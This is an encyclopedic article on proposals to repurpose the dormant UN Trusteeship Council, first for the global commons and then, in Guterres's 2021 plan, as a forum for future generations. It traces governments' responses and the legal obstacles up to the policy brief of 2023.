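# The Proposal to Repurpose the UN Trusteeship Council for Future Generations

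## The Trusteeship Council and earlier plans for it, 1945 to 2020

In September 2021 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), invited governments to turn the Trusteeship Council, a UN body with no work since 1994, into a forum that would deliberate on behalf of people not yet born. Governments did not adopt the idea, and in the UN policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), Guterres conceded that it "did not find favour among Member States" and recommended something else.

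By then the Council's future had been undecided for three decades. Some governments wanted to reuse it and others wanted to abolish it, but neither group succeeded, largely because of the Council's unusual membership and the rule for amending the UN Charter.

### What the Council did, and who sits on it

The UN Charter of 1945 set up six principal organs: the General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council, the Trusteeship Council, the International Court of Justice and the Secretariat. A principal organ can create subsidiary organs by resolution, without changing the Charter.

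The Trusteeship Council supervised eleven trust territories, seven in Africa and four in the Pacific. A state administered each one under UN oversight until the territory became self-governing or independent. Ten had been mandates of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and the eleventh was Somaliland, a former Italian colony.

The Council supervised the states that governed the trust territories. According to the Repertory of Practice, an official record of how UN organs apply the Charter, it examined an annual report from each administering state, received petitions from inhabitants and sent missions to observe conditions. In its last years, when only one territory remained, it still examined 212 written petitions and heard 35 petitioners in person. In one dispute, the Soviet Union accused the United States of a "policy of dismemberment and annexation" in the Pacific, and other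 members replied that the division of the territory did not go against the will of its people.

The Trusteeship Council supervised the states that administered trust territories, and its membership was meant to be split equally between those states and others. Every UN member that administered a trust territory had a seat, as did any permanent member of the Security Council that administered none. The General Assembly then elected enough other states, for three-year terms, to make the two groups equal. In the late 1940s six members administered territories: Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and the Soviet Union administered none but had seats as permanent members of the Security Council, so the Assembly elected four more states to bring the second group to six.

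As territories became independent, the states that had run them lost their claim to a seat unless they were permanent members, and the Assembly needed fewer elected members to match them. By the end of the 1960s, only Australia and the United States still administered territories. The other four permanent members, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, outnumbered them, so there were no elected seats to fill. Australia stopped sitting at the end of 1975. That left one administering power and four others, as Malta's ambassador to the UN, Joseph Cassar, noted in *Examen du rôle du Conseil de tutelle* (1995). The formula allowed for adding non-administering members but not for removing permanent ones. As a permanent member, the United States also kept its seat when it no longer had territories to administer.

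The last trust territory was the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands. In December 1990 the Security Council ended trusteeship over three of its four parts: Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands. The fourth, Palau, voted in November 1993 for free association with the United States, and the agreement took effect on 1 October 1994. In May 1994 the Trusteeship Council had already dropped its obligation to meet every year and decided to meet only when needed, at the call of its president, a majority of its members, the General Assembly or the Security Council. It suspended operations on 1 November 1994.

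The Trusteeship Council still exists. Every few years it meets for a few minutes to elect a president and a vice-president, posts that by custom alternate between France and the United Kingdom. At the latest session, in December 2025, the five members adopted an agenda, elected Jay Dharmadhikari of France and James Kariuki of the United Kingdom, took note of a letter from the Marshall Islands, and adjourned, according to a United Nations transcript. In that year's General Assembly debate, according to a UN summary, the Marshall Islands' representative called on the UN to apologise for 67 nuclear tests carried out between 1946 and 1958, when the Council was active and the United States administered the islands.

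### The price of changing the Charter

Giving the Council a different job, or abolishing it, would require amending the Charter under Article 108. Two thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment, and two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. With 193 members, that means 129 votes and 129 ratifications. A permanent member cannot veto the Assembly vote, but it can block an amendment afterwards by not ratifying it. The last amendment to take effect, in 1973, enlarged the Economic and Social Council.

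Abolishing the Trusteeship Council would require as many votes as reforming it. Leaving it idle requires no votes and, because it has no budget, costs almost nothing, which helps to explain why it has survived so long.

### A guardian for the global commons

The first plan to give the Council a new role came when its original role had almost ended. Guido de Marco, Malta's foreign minister, proposed that the Council become guardian of the "common heritage of mankind" while he was president of the General Assembly, from September 1990 to September 1991. Malta had brought that concept to the UN in 1967, when it argued that the deep seabed should belong to no state. A related term, the global commons, covers domains beyond any state's jurisdiction, usually the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space.

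In 1994 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended that the General Assembly begin the Article 108 procedure for amending the UN Charter in order to abolish the Trusteeship Council. Malta responded in June 1995 by asking the Assembly to put a review of the Council's role on its agenda.

Malta made two arguments in the memorandum that Cassar attached to the request. The first draws on the English legal idea of a trust, in which a trustee looks after something for someone else's benefit. The UN had done this for certain territories, and Malta reasoned that it could now do the same for what humanity holds in common. The second argument is administrative. Separate bodies dealt with the seabed, climate change, sustainable development and the environment with almost no coordination, although a change in one of these systems affects the others. The Council could coordinate their work. Malta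 also wanted it to coordinate work on human rights and on protecting people whose state had collapsed, which would make its role very broad. The memorandum lists the Council's five remaining members and does not propose adding any.

The Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of public figures, made a similar recommendation the same year in its report, *Our Global Neighbourhood*. It proposed giving the Council a mandate over the global commons, which it took to include the atmosphere, outer space, the oceans beyond national jurisdiction and the related systems that support human life.

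The General Assembly did not choose between these views. In resolution 50/55 of December 1995, *Review of the Role of the Trusteeship Council* (1995), it noted Malta's proposal and asked the Secretary-General to collect written comments from member states by the end of May 1996. Nineteen of the 185 member states at the time replied. Their answers, printed in the United Nations' *Examen del papel del Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (1996), are too few to establish the overall view of the membership, but they set out the disagreement more fully than any other document of the period.

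Eleven of the nineteen wanted the Council to end. Most said little more than that it had finished its work. Belarus listed the most objections. It said a Council for the common heritage would duplicate the UN Environment Programme and the International Maritime Organization, cost money the UN did not have, and operate through a body that many states associated with the colonial past. Antigua and Barbuda described itself as a leading supporter of protecting the common heritage, but thought an existing General Assembly committee should do the work. New Zealand thought Malta's plan was too narrow because it covered only a small part of what the environment required.

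The United States was the only permanent member to reply, and its reply mattered most because no amendment could succeed without its ratification. It observed that references to the Council and the trusteeship system appear throughout the Charter, from Article 7 to Article 101, and concluded that a new mandate would require a major amendment. It proposed to treat abolition as simple legal housekeeping, separate from any debate about a successor, which it expected to be complex, politicised and long. The two questions are somewhat harder to separate than this suggests, because deleting the Council would face the same ratification rule as transforming it and would also remove the one advantage Malta's plan had, an existing principal organ.

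Seven governments were open to a new role for the Council, or at least to more discussion: Italy, Lesotho, Malta, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Slovenia and Sweden. Lesotho acknowledged constitutional problems but thought states could solve them as part of a wider revision of the Charter. Malta changed its position somewhat, now arguing that each principal organ stands for a principle, which for the Trusteeship Council was mutual trust and shared responsibility, and that removing one would upset the balance of the Charter. This was more an argument against abolishing the Council than for giving it any particular new task.

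Sweden's reply was the most exacting of the sympathetic ones. Sweden thought that a UN body responsible for the global commons could play a fundamental part in sustainable development. It also said that either a principal or a subsidiary organ could fill this role, and that a reconstituted Trusteeship Council would need new functions, powers and members. If a subsidiary organ would serve equally well, the case for using the Council rests on its status as a principal organ, and that case has to be strong enough to justify the trouble of amending the UN Charter.

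Norway agreed that the Council had fulfilled its mandate but doubted that formally deleting it would achieve much. It suggested avoiding unnecessary meetings and reports instead, which is roughly what happened in practice.

Kofi Annan succeeded Boutros-Ghali in 1997. His reform programme that July, *Renewing the United Nations*, observed that member states appeared to have decided to keep the Council. It proposed making the Council the forum in which they would exercise collective trusteeship over the global environment and common areas such as the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. The proposal was not carried out. In March 2005, Annan's report *In Larger Freedom* advised governments to delete the Council from the Charter.

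This time governments agreed. At the World Summit in September 2005, heads of state and government noted that the Council no longer met and had no remaining functions, and declared that "we should delete Chapter XIII of the Charter", the chapter that establishes it, along with references to the Council in Chapter XII. They never did so. They also resolved to remove the Charter's obsolete references to "enemy states", meaning the UN's opponents in the Second World War, but those are still there too. New Zealand had suggested in 1996 that states delete such obsolete provisions together in one amendment. That would have been efficient, but it also meant that an uncontroversial deletion had to wait until governments agreed on more substantial changes, which they have not done.

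### Speaking for people not yet born

These plans mention future generations as the people who would benefit from a well-kept ocean or atmosphere. In a lecture in Genoa in April 1991, which Cassar quotes, de Marco listed the rights of future generations among the things the Council should protect, beside the seabed and the climate. Lesotho and Sweden also mentioned future generations. But the plans centred on places and resources, and did not make the Council a general spokesman for the unborn on matters such as public debt or weapons. Guterres's 2021 report also describes the earlier proposals as plans for the global commons, in a passage reproduced in SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons*.

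The effort to represent future generations took place elsewhere. "Future generations" here means people who do not yet exist, not today's young people, although UN debates have often conflated the two. Their advocates usually appeal to intergenerational equity, the principle that the living owe fair treatment to those who come after them. The UN Charter opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war. The United Nations brief of 2023 dates the first General Assembly resolution to mention future generations to October 1961 and counts at least 394 such resolutions by January 2023. In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on what present generations owe to future ones.

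None of this created an office or forum to act on the promises. The nearest attempt began at the 2012 UN Conference on Sustainable Development in Rio de Janeiro, where governments asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon for a report on the needs of future generations. Ban's 2013 report (A/68/322) set out several options. Governments could appoint a high commissioner or special envoy to speak for future generations, or make the subject a standing item at the high-level political forum, the UN's regular meeting on sustainable development. UN agencies could coordinate their work on it through the board of their heads. The coordination made progress, but governments did not pursue the other options.

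That outcome suggests that legal obstacles alone don't explain why the Council was never put to new use. A majority in the General Assembly could have approved an envoy or an agenda item without amending the Charter. Many governments seem to have been willing to mention future generations in resolutions but less willing to give them a representative, whatever the procedure.

Meanwhile, some philosophers were arguing for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermism demands more than intergenerational equity, which asks the living to be fair to their successors, because it also concerns what the living should prioritize. The 2023 brief cites projections that more than 10 billion people will be born before the end of this century alone.

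In a 2020 declaration for the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, member states pledged to strengthen global governance for "present and coming generations" and asked Guterres for recommendations.

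## The 2021 proposal and the case for it

Guterres replied in September 2021 with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a sixty-page report with dozens of proposals on subjects from vaccines to outer space. It devotes only a few sentences to the Trusteeship Council, and they are more tentative than some later commentary suggests.

### What Guterres proposed

In paragraph 57, Guterres argued that future generations are "by definition, unrepresented in today's decision-making" and cannot explain what they need, so governments could consider forums to act for them "as their trustees". In paragraph 58 he listed three options that governments and campaigners had already suggested: a commissioner or ombudsperson, a commission of global guardians, and a repurposed Trusteeship Council. He did not choose among them, but he proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations, a UN official who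 would represent people born over the coming century. One of the envoy's first tasks could be to explore with governments how the Council might give those people a voice.

In paragraph 125, Guterres acknowledged that decisions about the UN's principal organs belong to member states and recalled the earlier plans for the global commons. He then invited states to consider making the Council available as a "multi-stakeholder body", in which scientists, campaigners or businesses take part alongside governments. It would above all serve as "a deliberative forum to act on behalf of succeeding generations". It could also advise on the long-term governance of the global commons, on global risks, and on global public goods, meaning benefits such as disease control that no state can secure alone. He thus gave future generations priority over the commons, which had come first in earlier plans.

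Guterres proposed the envoy outright but only invited states to consider the Council. He also passed the idea for study to a High-level Advisory Board led by former heads of state or government, which "could" take the Council into account when it looked for gaps in the management of global public goods (paragraph 102). A Summit of the Future would follow, in September 2023 if governments agreed. The seven topics he suggested for it included a Declaration on Future Generations but not the Council, although the board's findings might have added it to the agenda.

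Guterres also wrote in the United Nations report that better governance of the commons and of public goods "does not require new institutions". Reviving a dormant organ fits that view better than creating a new one, which may be part of the Council's appeal.

The invitation leaves most of the design open. Guterres did not say which states would join the five existing members, or whether non-governmental participants would be guests or have full membership, which the Charter does not now allow them. He also did not explain how the Council would vote, or whether future generations would be represented on it by the envoy, an independent panel, or government delegates who also have their own countries' interests to defend. He did not say who would receive the Council's advice. The General Assembly would be the obvious choice, since the Council used to work under its authority, but nothing in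 paragraph 125 would oblige the Assembly or anyone else to respond.

### A trustee for people or for the commons

The argument from intergenerational justice begins with an imbalance of power. People alive now decide how much carbon to emit and how much debt to run up, and people who do not yet exist will live with many of the results but cannot vote, bargain or protest. Thomas Hale, an Oxford political scientist who had played a small part in the consultation for the report, called the interests of future people "shadow interests" in *'Our Common Agenda'*, an article he published when the report came out. He pointed out that future people, unlike even the most marginalised people today, have no means of resistance.

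*Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) adds that a system of government earns its legitimacy partly by taking account of everyone whose lives it predictably affects. Future people are among them, so somebody has to put their case. A trustee suits this role because trustees need only a duty to act in the interests of the people they serve, not instructions from them.

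National law already gives future generations some protection. A survey cited by Hale and colleagues found that 81 of 196 national constitutions mentioned future generations by 2021. In the same year, Germany's constitutional court ruled that one generation may not use up a large part of the country's carbon budget if this would leave later ones with drastic cuts and a severe loss of freedom. However, courts can only do this where a constitution or statute gives them something to enforce. The case for a UN trustee is strongest for the many things that will affect future people but lie outside any one country's law, such as the state of the oceans.

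Supporters disagreed about what the trustee would look after. *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council*, by the Parliament of the World's Religions, an international interfaith organisation, was the clearest endorsement. It backed paragraph 125 in full and drafted a Charter amendment under which the Council would "act as trustee for and in the best interests of future generations", especially in managing the global commons. The stated purpose was to preserve future generations' right of self-determination and to prevent actions that would foreclose it, wording that recalls the Council's original work with trust territories. Under the amendment, future people would be the beneficiaries, and the commons would be the main thing held in trust for them.

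The draft gives the Council a new responsibility but leaves its membership unchanged, so on its own it would make the five permanent members of the Security Council the trustees of future generations. The Parliament of the World's Religions repeated the request in *Repurposing the UN Trusteeship Council as a Forum on Future Generations*, which it sent to the planners of the 2024 summit. By then, Guterres had already recommended a different body.

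In Project Syndicate in October 2021, María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the General Assembly, and Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia, welcomed a different kind of Council. It would oversee the governance of the ocean, the atmosphere and outer space, improve the delivery of public goods and respond to global threats. They mentioned future generations only in relation to the proposed declaration, not the Council. Their Council is closer to the one Malta wanted in 1995, and it is stronger than the one Guterres described because it would oversee the atmosphere rather than give advice about it.

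An article in SDG Action described a Council that would act as trustee of the commons and also as "a trustee of the future".

The World Future Council, a group that campaigns for the rights of future generations, is harder to count as a supporter. Its submission for the 2024 summit wrongly described the repurposing of the Trusteeship Council as one of the ways the UN had already brought future generations into its decisions. It explicitly endorsed the special envoy, which it had advocated since 2007, and also wanted representatives with real authority at regional, national and local level. Its website describes an official with the right and duty to object when lawmakers ignore future generations, and even to sue, which is far more power than an advisory forum would have.

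### The longtermist argument

Devex, a news outlet that covers international development, presented Guterres's report as the arrival of longtermism at the UN. Guterres wrote that humanity could now cause its own extinction and that the UN should do more to identify such dangers. Longtermists share those concerns, but their argument rests on much larger numbers of future people.

The first part of the case is about how many people may be affected. Our species is more than 200,000 years old, and according to Hale and colleagues we belong to roughly its 10,000th generation. They see no clear reason to rule out a similar number of generations to come, in which case future people would outnumber the living many times over. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* puts the number of people at stake in the trillions and notes that none of them has any representation today.

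The second part concerns existential risks, which could cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Hale and colleagues discuss nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that governments underinvest in protection for two reasons. First, a country that reduces such a risk pays the whole cost but receives only a small share of the benefit, because everyone else becomes safer too. Second, most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet, so they cannot reward the politicians who protected them.

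Political short-termism makes this worse. A danger that is unlikely in any one term of office becomes much more likely over a lifetime. If the risk is a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Pandemics are an example. Before COVID-19, the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing them, and Hale and colleagues estimate that the whole world spent little more than twice that. They compare this with projected economic losses from COVID-19 of more than $50 trillion.

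Guterres's own horizon was much shorter. He wrote of the 10.9 billion people who, on UN projections, will be born this century, and gave the envoy a remit of about a hundred years. About eight billion people were alive in 2021, so that is fewer than one and a half future people for each living person. If even one trillion people are yet to be born, the ratio is more than a hundred to one. Many people in the UN think on an even shorter timescale. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024), which brings together the heads of UN agencies, observed that people commonly describe duties to the future as duties to their children and grandchildren.

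The choice of horizon makes little difference for many policies. Hale and colleagues think the world spends far too little on the largest risks even if only people alive today count. The horizon matters more for a trustee's priorities. A trustee for the people of this century would worry about schools and debt as well as catastrophes, but one acting for trillions of people would have reason to put survival ahead of almost everything else.

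The longtermist argument also changes who the beneficiary is. Hale and colleagues want a declaration to cover "ensuring generations have the opportunity to live in the first place", but one can accept intergenerational equity without accepting a duty to make sure that later generations exist. A related puzzle arises within this century. In *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a background paper for Guterres's report, David Steven of the UN Foundation and Bojan Francuz of the Center on International Cooperation pointed out that investing in people now will lead to smaller future generations with better lives. A trustee would need a view on whether that is a gain, and could not derive one from the number of expected births or the meaning of "trustee".

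This does not mean that longtermists support the Council. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI), which works with UN staff and diplomats on these subjects, drew up a plan in July 2022 to influence the follow-up to Guterres's report. SI (2022) counted 69 proposals, judged 15 relevant to long-term governance and gave priority to seven. These included the envoy, the declaration, the advisory board and a regular UN report on global risks, but not the Council. SI wanted the declaration to cover people born after 2100, so it did not leave out the Council for lack of interest in the distant future. It also named the Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal researchers, as a source of expertise for the declaration, but did not link the group to the Council.

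In a 2023 Oxford brief, Hale and colleagues, including the philosopher Toby Ord, asked for an official voice for future generations and a forum where governments could discuss their interests. They considered the official voice more urgent. They called the Trusteeship Council "perhaps the most weighty institutional form" for the forum but also listed four alternatives, without recommending any one option: a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, a new council like the one for human rights, an informal group of interested states, or a wider mandate for the high-level political forum on sustainable development. A later joint submission, coordinated by Future of Climate Cooperation and endorsed by Hale and by Malou Estier of the Simon Institute, asked for an envoy and a "Forum for Future Generations" without mentioning the Council. Both groups wanted functions that the Council might have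 performed, but neither document commits them to the Council itself.

### Who can speak for the unborn?

People who have not been born cannot choose or dismiss a representative, as a lawyer's clients or a member of parliament's voters can, or tell her that she has misunderstood them. Hale acknowledged this difficulty when he wrote that others can "aim—or claim" to represent future people. Governments or campaigners could present their own preferences as those of future people, who could not contradict them.

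Hale and colleagues reply by comparing future people with young children, whose interests institutions protect although the children cannot argue for themselves. They add that a representative does not need to know what future people will want. Whatever their values, future people will need a habitable planet and the freedom to make their own choices, so the representative can concentrate on threats to those. The Parliament's emphasis on self-determination also avoids the need to predict what future people will want.

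This is a good answer when an action would permanently close off options, as extinction would. It gives much less guidance when both courses of action would leave future generations with a burden. For example, nuclear power reduces carbon emissions but produces waste that remains dangerous for a very long time, so honest trustees could disagree about it. The comparison with children is also incomplete, because a court can remove a child's bad guardian and the child can complain after growing up.

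The old trusteeship system had such safeguards, since the Council supervised the trustees and inhabitants could petition it. Under the 2021 proposal, the Council would itself become a trustee, with no supervisor and with beneficiaries who could not petition it. As a partial remedy, Hale and colleagues suggest reviewing the principles of their declaration about every 25 years, so that people unborn at one review could take part in the next. A Council could do the same, although it would correct mistakes only after a generation had lived with them.

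Steven and Francuz offer a way to make the guesswork more disciplined. They ask readers to imagine being reborn in 2071 to a woman chosen at random from the 138 million who will give birth that year, and to say what they would want the world to have done by then. Their own answers include avoiding global catastrophe, preventing war in the country of one's birth, and investing in the girls who will become mothers and grandmothers. An institution to speak for the unborn comes last on their list of eight. The exercise makes future people easier to picture, but the answers still come from two people living in 2021.

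### The needs of people alive today

More than 700 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2018, according to figures that Hale and colleagues cite. They themselves ask why anyone should spend scarce time and effort on future generations when people today are in such need. Part of their reply is that preventing a crisis usually costs less than recovering from one, so many measures serve both present and future generations.

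Steven and Francuz also argue that helping future people means, to a large extent, helping poor countries, and often the people who live there now. They calculate that 85 per cent of the people yet to be born this century will be born in Africa or Asia. Countries that are now poor or lower-middle-income will account for 71 per cent of those births, and today's rich countries for only 8 per cent. As an example, they cite an estimate that girls' secondary education is worth $15 trillion to $30 trillion in the women's own lifetime earnings, and they expect the benefits to later generations to be at least as large.

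The two causes therefore overlap, but they still conflict in some cases. Money spent on a seed bank or on research into rare catastrophes cannot be spent on a clinic. The geographical reply also depends on the shorter horizon, because where people will be born before 2100 is little evidence of where they will live in a thousand years.

Accepting the reply would be expensive for some governments. Adam Day of the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research raised this shortly before the report appeared, in IPS's *Is it Time to Create a UN Political Body for Climate Change?*. He asked whether wealthy countries would take seriously that most future people will be born in poorer ones, since this would require "major shifts of resources". A Council that pressed the point would be asking rich governments for money on behalf of other countries' descendants, which is harder than asking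 them to think about their own.

### Advice without power

Guterres proposed a Council that could only deliberate and advise. National experience suggests that it is hard to decide how much power such a body should have. Finland set up a parliamentary Committee for the Future in 1993, and a handful of other countries have since created commissioners or similar bodies. Steven and Francuz found that governments tend to close or sideline the more powerful ones, often after an election, while the weaker ones cannot protect future generations effectively. An advisory Council might therefore last longer than a more powerful one but achieve less.

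Hale thought that even bodies with no say in decisions could be useful, because good information helps people today understand their own long-term interests. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Hale also suggested that a reformed Council might, under certain conditions, resist short-term pressure as central banks and pension funds do. That comparison is less convincing, because central banks set interest rates and pension funds control money, so their independence protects decisions they make. The Council would have no such decisions to protect, and its delegates would take instructions from their governments.

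The article in SDG Action took nearly the opposite view to paragraph 125, arguing that the Council should focus on action and leave deliberation to others. It proposed that scientific networks supply the evidence, so that the Council would not spend time hearing experts. It also proposed that the Council work with international lenders to help countries that would find it costly to take part. It did not explain how the Council would get governments to act.

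Guterres's account of the problem partly supports the objection. He wrote that short-term calculations still dominate policy even though the world has more capacity than ever to think about the long term, with climate and population models that extend to the end of the century and beyond. If so, a lack of advice is not governments' main problem. A principal organ might make the advice harder to ignore, particularly if governments had to respond to it publicly, but Guterres did not propose requiring them to do so.

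## How governments responded, 2021 to 2023

Repurposing the Council was one of about ninety proposals in Guterres's report, and in the autumn of 2021 governments mainly debated how to discuss them. The General Assembly held a first debate on 11 October. The meeting summary in UN Web TV's *General Assembly* describes broad support for stronger international cooperation, but Russia found parts of the report ambiguous and detached from the UN's work. Morocco, like some other speakers, asked for Security Council reform. The summary does not mention the Trusteeship Council, but it condenses nineteen speeches into about a page. China and Russia spoke that day, but the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Malta did not.

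A second, informal meeting followed on 25 October. According to *UN Member States Begin Discussing Proposals in Our Common Agenda*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, governments disagreed about procedure. The European Union, the Nordic countries and several groups that included both richer and poorer states wanted a short resolution welcoming the report as a basis for talks. Pakistan said that a group of like-minded countries preferred a working group and did not want to be rushed into any resolution.

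### Pakistan's objections

Pakistan's ambassador also objected to the Council itself. *Statement by Ambassador Munir Akram* (2021) called the proposal "problematic at several levels" and gave three reasons: decolonisation was unfinished, a Charter amendment would be cumbersome, and several existing bodies already dealt with the global commons. In 1996 Pakistan had been more open to a new role for the Council.

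The decolonisation argument is weaker in law than it sounds. The UN still listed seventeen non-self-governing territories, but none was a trust territory, and a General Assembly committee monitored their progress. The Charter allows a state to place a territory under trusteeship voluntarily, which could in theory give the Council work again, but no state has ever done this. The argument may have mattered more as symbolism, because giving the Council another job could suggest that the UN considered decolonisation finished. IISD recorded a stronger version of the objection from a speaker it did not name, who said the Council could not be put to another use because decolonisation was incomplete.

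Akram's point about the commons was one that Belarus had made against Malta's plan in 1996, and it addressed only part of Guterres's proposal. Akram described a forum for "emerging challenges and global commons" and left out future generations, which Guterres had put first. Many bodies dealt with the oceans or the climate, but none had the job of representing people not yet born.

In another complaint about the report as a whole, Akram said he feared that well-funded non-governmental groups from rich countries would drown out the fewer and less influential ones from the South. He did not raise this about the Council, but it would have been a fair question, since Guterres had proposed a multi-stakeholder body without specifying who would take part.

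On 15 November the Assembly adopted a procedural resolution introduced by Rwanda. According to UN Web TV, the resolution welcomed Guterres's report. It did not commit governments to repurposing the Council or to any of the other proposals. At the same meeting the Assembly began a debate on Security Council reform, which, like the future of the Trusteeship Council, governments had discussed for decades without amending the Charter.

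### The consultations of early 2022

While governments prepared for detailed talks, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, helped run a four-week online consultation with more than eighty participants. Nudhara Yusuf's summary, *Global Governance Innovation* (2022), reports that participants generally agreed that a principal organ should convene and monitor discussions about the global commons. They were less sure how to change the Council's mandate and structure, given the difficulty of Charter reform. They also doubted whether the Council would have the capacity to do the work, and whether anyone could put its recommendations into practice.

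The consultation is modest evidence of support. Only 26 people are listed as answering the questions about Guterres's proposals, and they did not speak for governments. Their agreement also concerned the commons, while future generations came up mainly in a suggestion that the Council, the envoy and the declaration should all support a new scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Other participants preferred new institutions, such as a "Global Resilience Council", because they thought there was no time to wait for old ones to reform.

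The Assembly held its own consultations in five two-day sessions in February and March, according to IISD's *Our Common Agenda Proposals Advance*. The fourth, which covered future generations, opened on 3 March, a day after the Assembly voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Many speakers spent part of their speeches on the war.

Akram spoke again at that session for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that includes many small island states. His *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2022) was much milder than his statement for Pakistan. The Group asked that any new forum for future generations not overlap with existing mandates, and the last line of the statement called for "further information" on repurposing the Council. The Group made similar requests about the envoy, the declaration, the advisory board and the Summit of the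 Future, so the line doesn't show particular hostility to the Council. A coalition of that size usually has to settle on wording that all its members can accept, and a request for information doesn't commit any of them to a position.

Several other governments did not mention the Trusteeship Council when they might have. The United Kingdom, which has a permanent seat on it, did not refer to it in statements at the fourth and fifth sessions. In *Protecting our planet and being prepared for the future*, Tom Woodroffe welcomed a proposed report on global risks and asked for more detail about an emergency platform. In *Expressing our support for the Secretary-General's vision*, James Roscoe backed a reformed UN but asked governments to be mindful of its budget. Olivier Maes of Luxembourg, speaking also for Belgium and the Netherlands in *Informal consultations on the report of the Secretary-General*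 (2022), discussed campaign groups' access to the UN and the UN's finances. In July, the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on EU Priorities at the United Nations* (2022) endorsed several of Guterres's ideas, including a youth office and a scientific advisory board, but did not mention the Trusteeship Council.

Guterres summed up the consultations on 10 March in a speech that the UN published as *Climate Crisis Past Point of No Return, Secretary-General Says*. He said the talks had given a sense of which proposals had broad support, which might not, and which needed more dialogue. He reported "strong support" for acting more robustly on behalf of future generations. He did not mention the Trusteeship Council in that passage, but near the end he offered to support governments' discussions about it and other UN bodies, including the Security Council. He also said a Pact for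 the Future might contain a declaration on future generations and "mechanisms" for taking their interests into account, but he did not say what those mechanisms would be.

In the same speech, Guterres announced that Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, would lead the High-level Advisory Board. He asked its members to work "in light of existing institutional and legal arrangements" and to bear in mind governments' calls not to duplicate bodies that worked well. This left room for a new role for the Council but did little to encourage the board to recommend one that required changing the Charter.

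### Three legal routes

Guterres had not said how the Council would acquire its new job, and the strength of the objections depends partly on that.

Amending the Charter would have been the most thorough method, because governments could have rewritten the Council's functions and membership together and given non-governmental participants a formal place. An amendment would have needed 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members of the Security Council. In the United States, ratification would normally require the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

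Pakistan and participants in the Stimson consultation openly raised the difficulty of amending the Charter. One can also infer a problem that Akram's statements do not mention. If governments had agreed to amend the Charter for the Trusteeship Council, those that wanted more seats on the Security Council would have had a reason to insist on changing both councils together. Morocco's speech in October 2021 shows how easily a debate about Guterres's report could turn to that subject.

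The Assembly might instead have tried to give the Council new work by resolution, without changing the membership set by the Charter. This would probably have required two thirds of those voting, the threshold Article 18 sets for decisions on the operation of the trusteeship system, but no ratifications. However, the Charter's chapter on the Trusteeship Council describes its powers in terms of trust territories and has no equivalent of Article 66, which expressly lets the Assembly assign extra functions to the Economic and Social Council. An opponent could reasonably argue that the Assembly therefore has no power to give the Trusteeship Council other work.

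A supporter could reply that UN practice has stretched the Charter before. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important Security Council decisions, yet states, including the permanent members, have long accepted that an abstention by one of them does not block a decision. But the United States had already said in 1996 that a new mandate for the Trusteeship Council would require a major amendment.

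The Council would also have had to cooperate. It decides by a majority of members present and voting, without a veto, so with all five present, three could decline the work. The other 188 UN members would have no vote, though the Council could presumably invite them, along with scientists and campaigners, to speak, since it sets its own rules of procedure and once heard petitioners in person. Five nuclear-armed states would also be awkward trustees for future generations who will mostly be born in poorer countries. This point is also an inference from the Charter's membership rules, and Akram did not argue it for either Pakistan or the Group of 77.

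The easiest legal route was to leave the Trusteeship Council alone and create a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, as Article 22 of the UN Charter allows. This requires a majority of those voting, or two thirds if the Assembly treats the question as an important one, and no state has a veto. The Assembly created the Human Rights Council this way in 2006, by 170 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. The Assembly could also have chosen any membership it wanted for a body on future generations, and let campaigners and scientists take part.

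Governments could still have blocked such a body. The Assembly usually prefers consensus, so a determined minority can delay or weaken a proposal, and governments can later underfund an institution. The Group of 77's warning about overlapping mandates applies to a new organ at least as much as to an existing one. The Assembly could also have abolished the new body with another resolution, whereas the Trusteeship Council has survived three decades of plans to abolish it.

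### From the Council to a commission

Between June and September 2022, the ambassadors of Fiji and the Netherlands, Satyendra Prasad and Yoka Brandt, led consultations on a declaration on future generations. They set out the results in an "elements paper", a list of what the declaration might contain. According to the United Nations brief of March 2023, the paper said that decisions at every level should take the interests of future generations into account. It listed prerequisites for a sustainable future, including the health of the planet, peace and the safe development of technology. It also said that more could be done to build up evidence about future effects and use it in important policies and programmes. Guterres applied this last point to the UN's own work.

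The Group of 77 had set out its priorities in August, while the paper was still being prepared. Speaking for the Group, Akram said fairness within the present generation was "the only possible path" to fairness between generations. He argued that most future people would be born in developing countries, so the declaration should focus on carrying out existing commitments and on the finance and technology those countries needed to do so. The statement does not mention the Council, but its argument would count against any institution that looked like a substitute for aid, whichever legal route created it.

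Guterres took up much of this in March 2023 in the United Nations brief, the first in a series preparing for the Summit of the Future, which by then was due in 2024. He wrote that the first thing governments should do for future generations was to keep their promises to people already alive, and he denied any trade-off between the two. He also dropped the proposal to repurpose the Council, saying that governments did not favour it but that the idea of a dedicated forum had gained considerable support.

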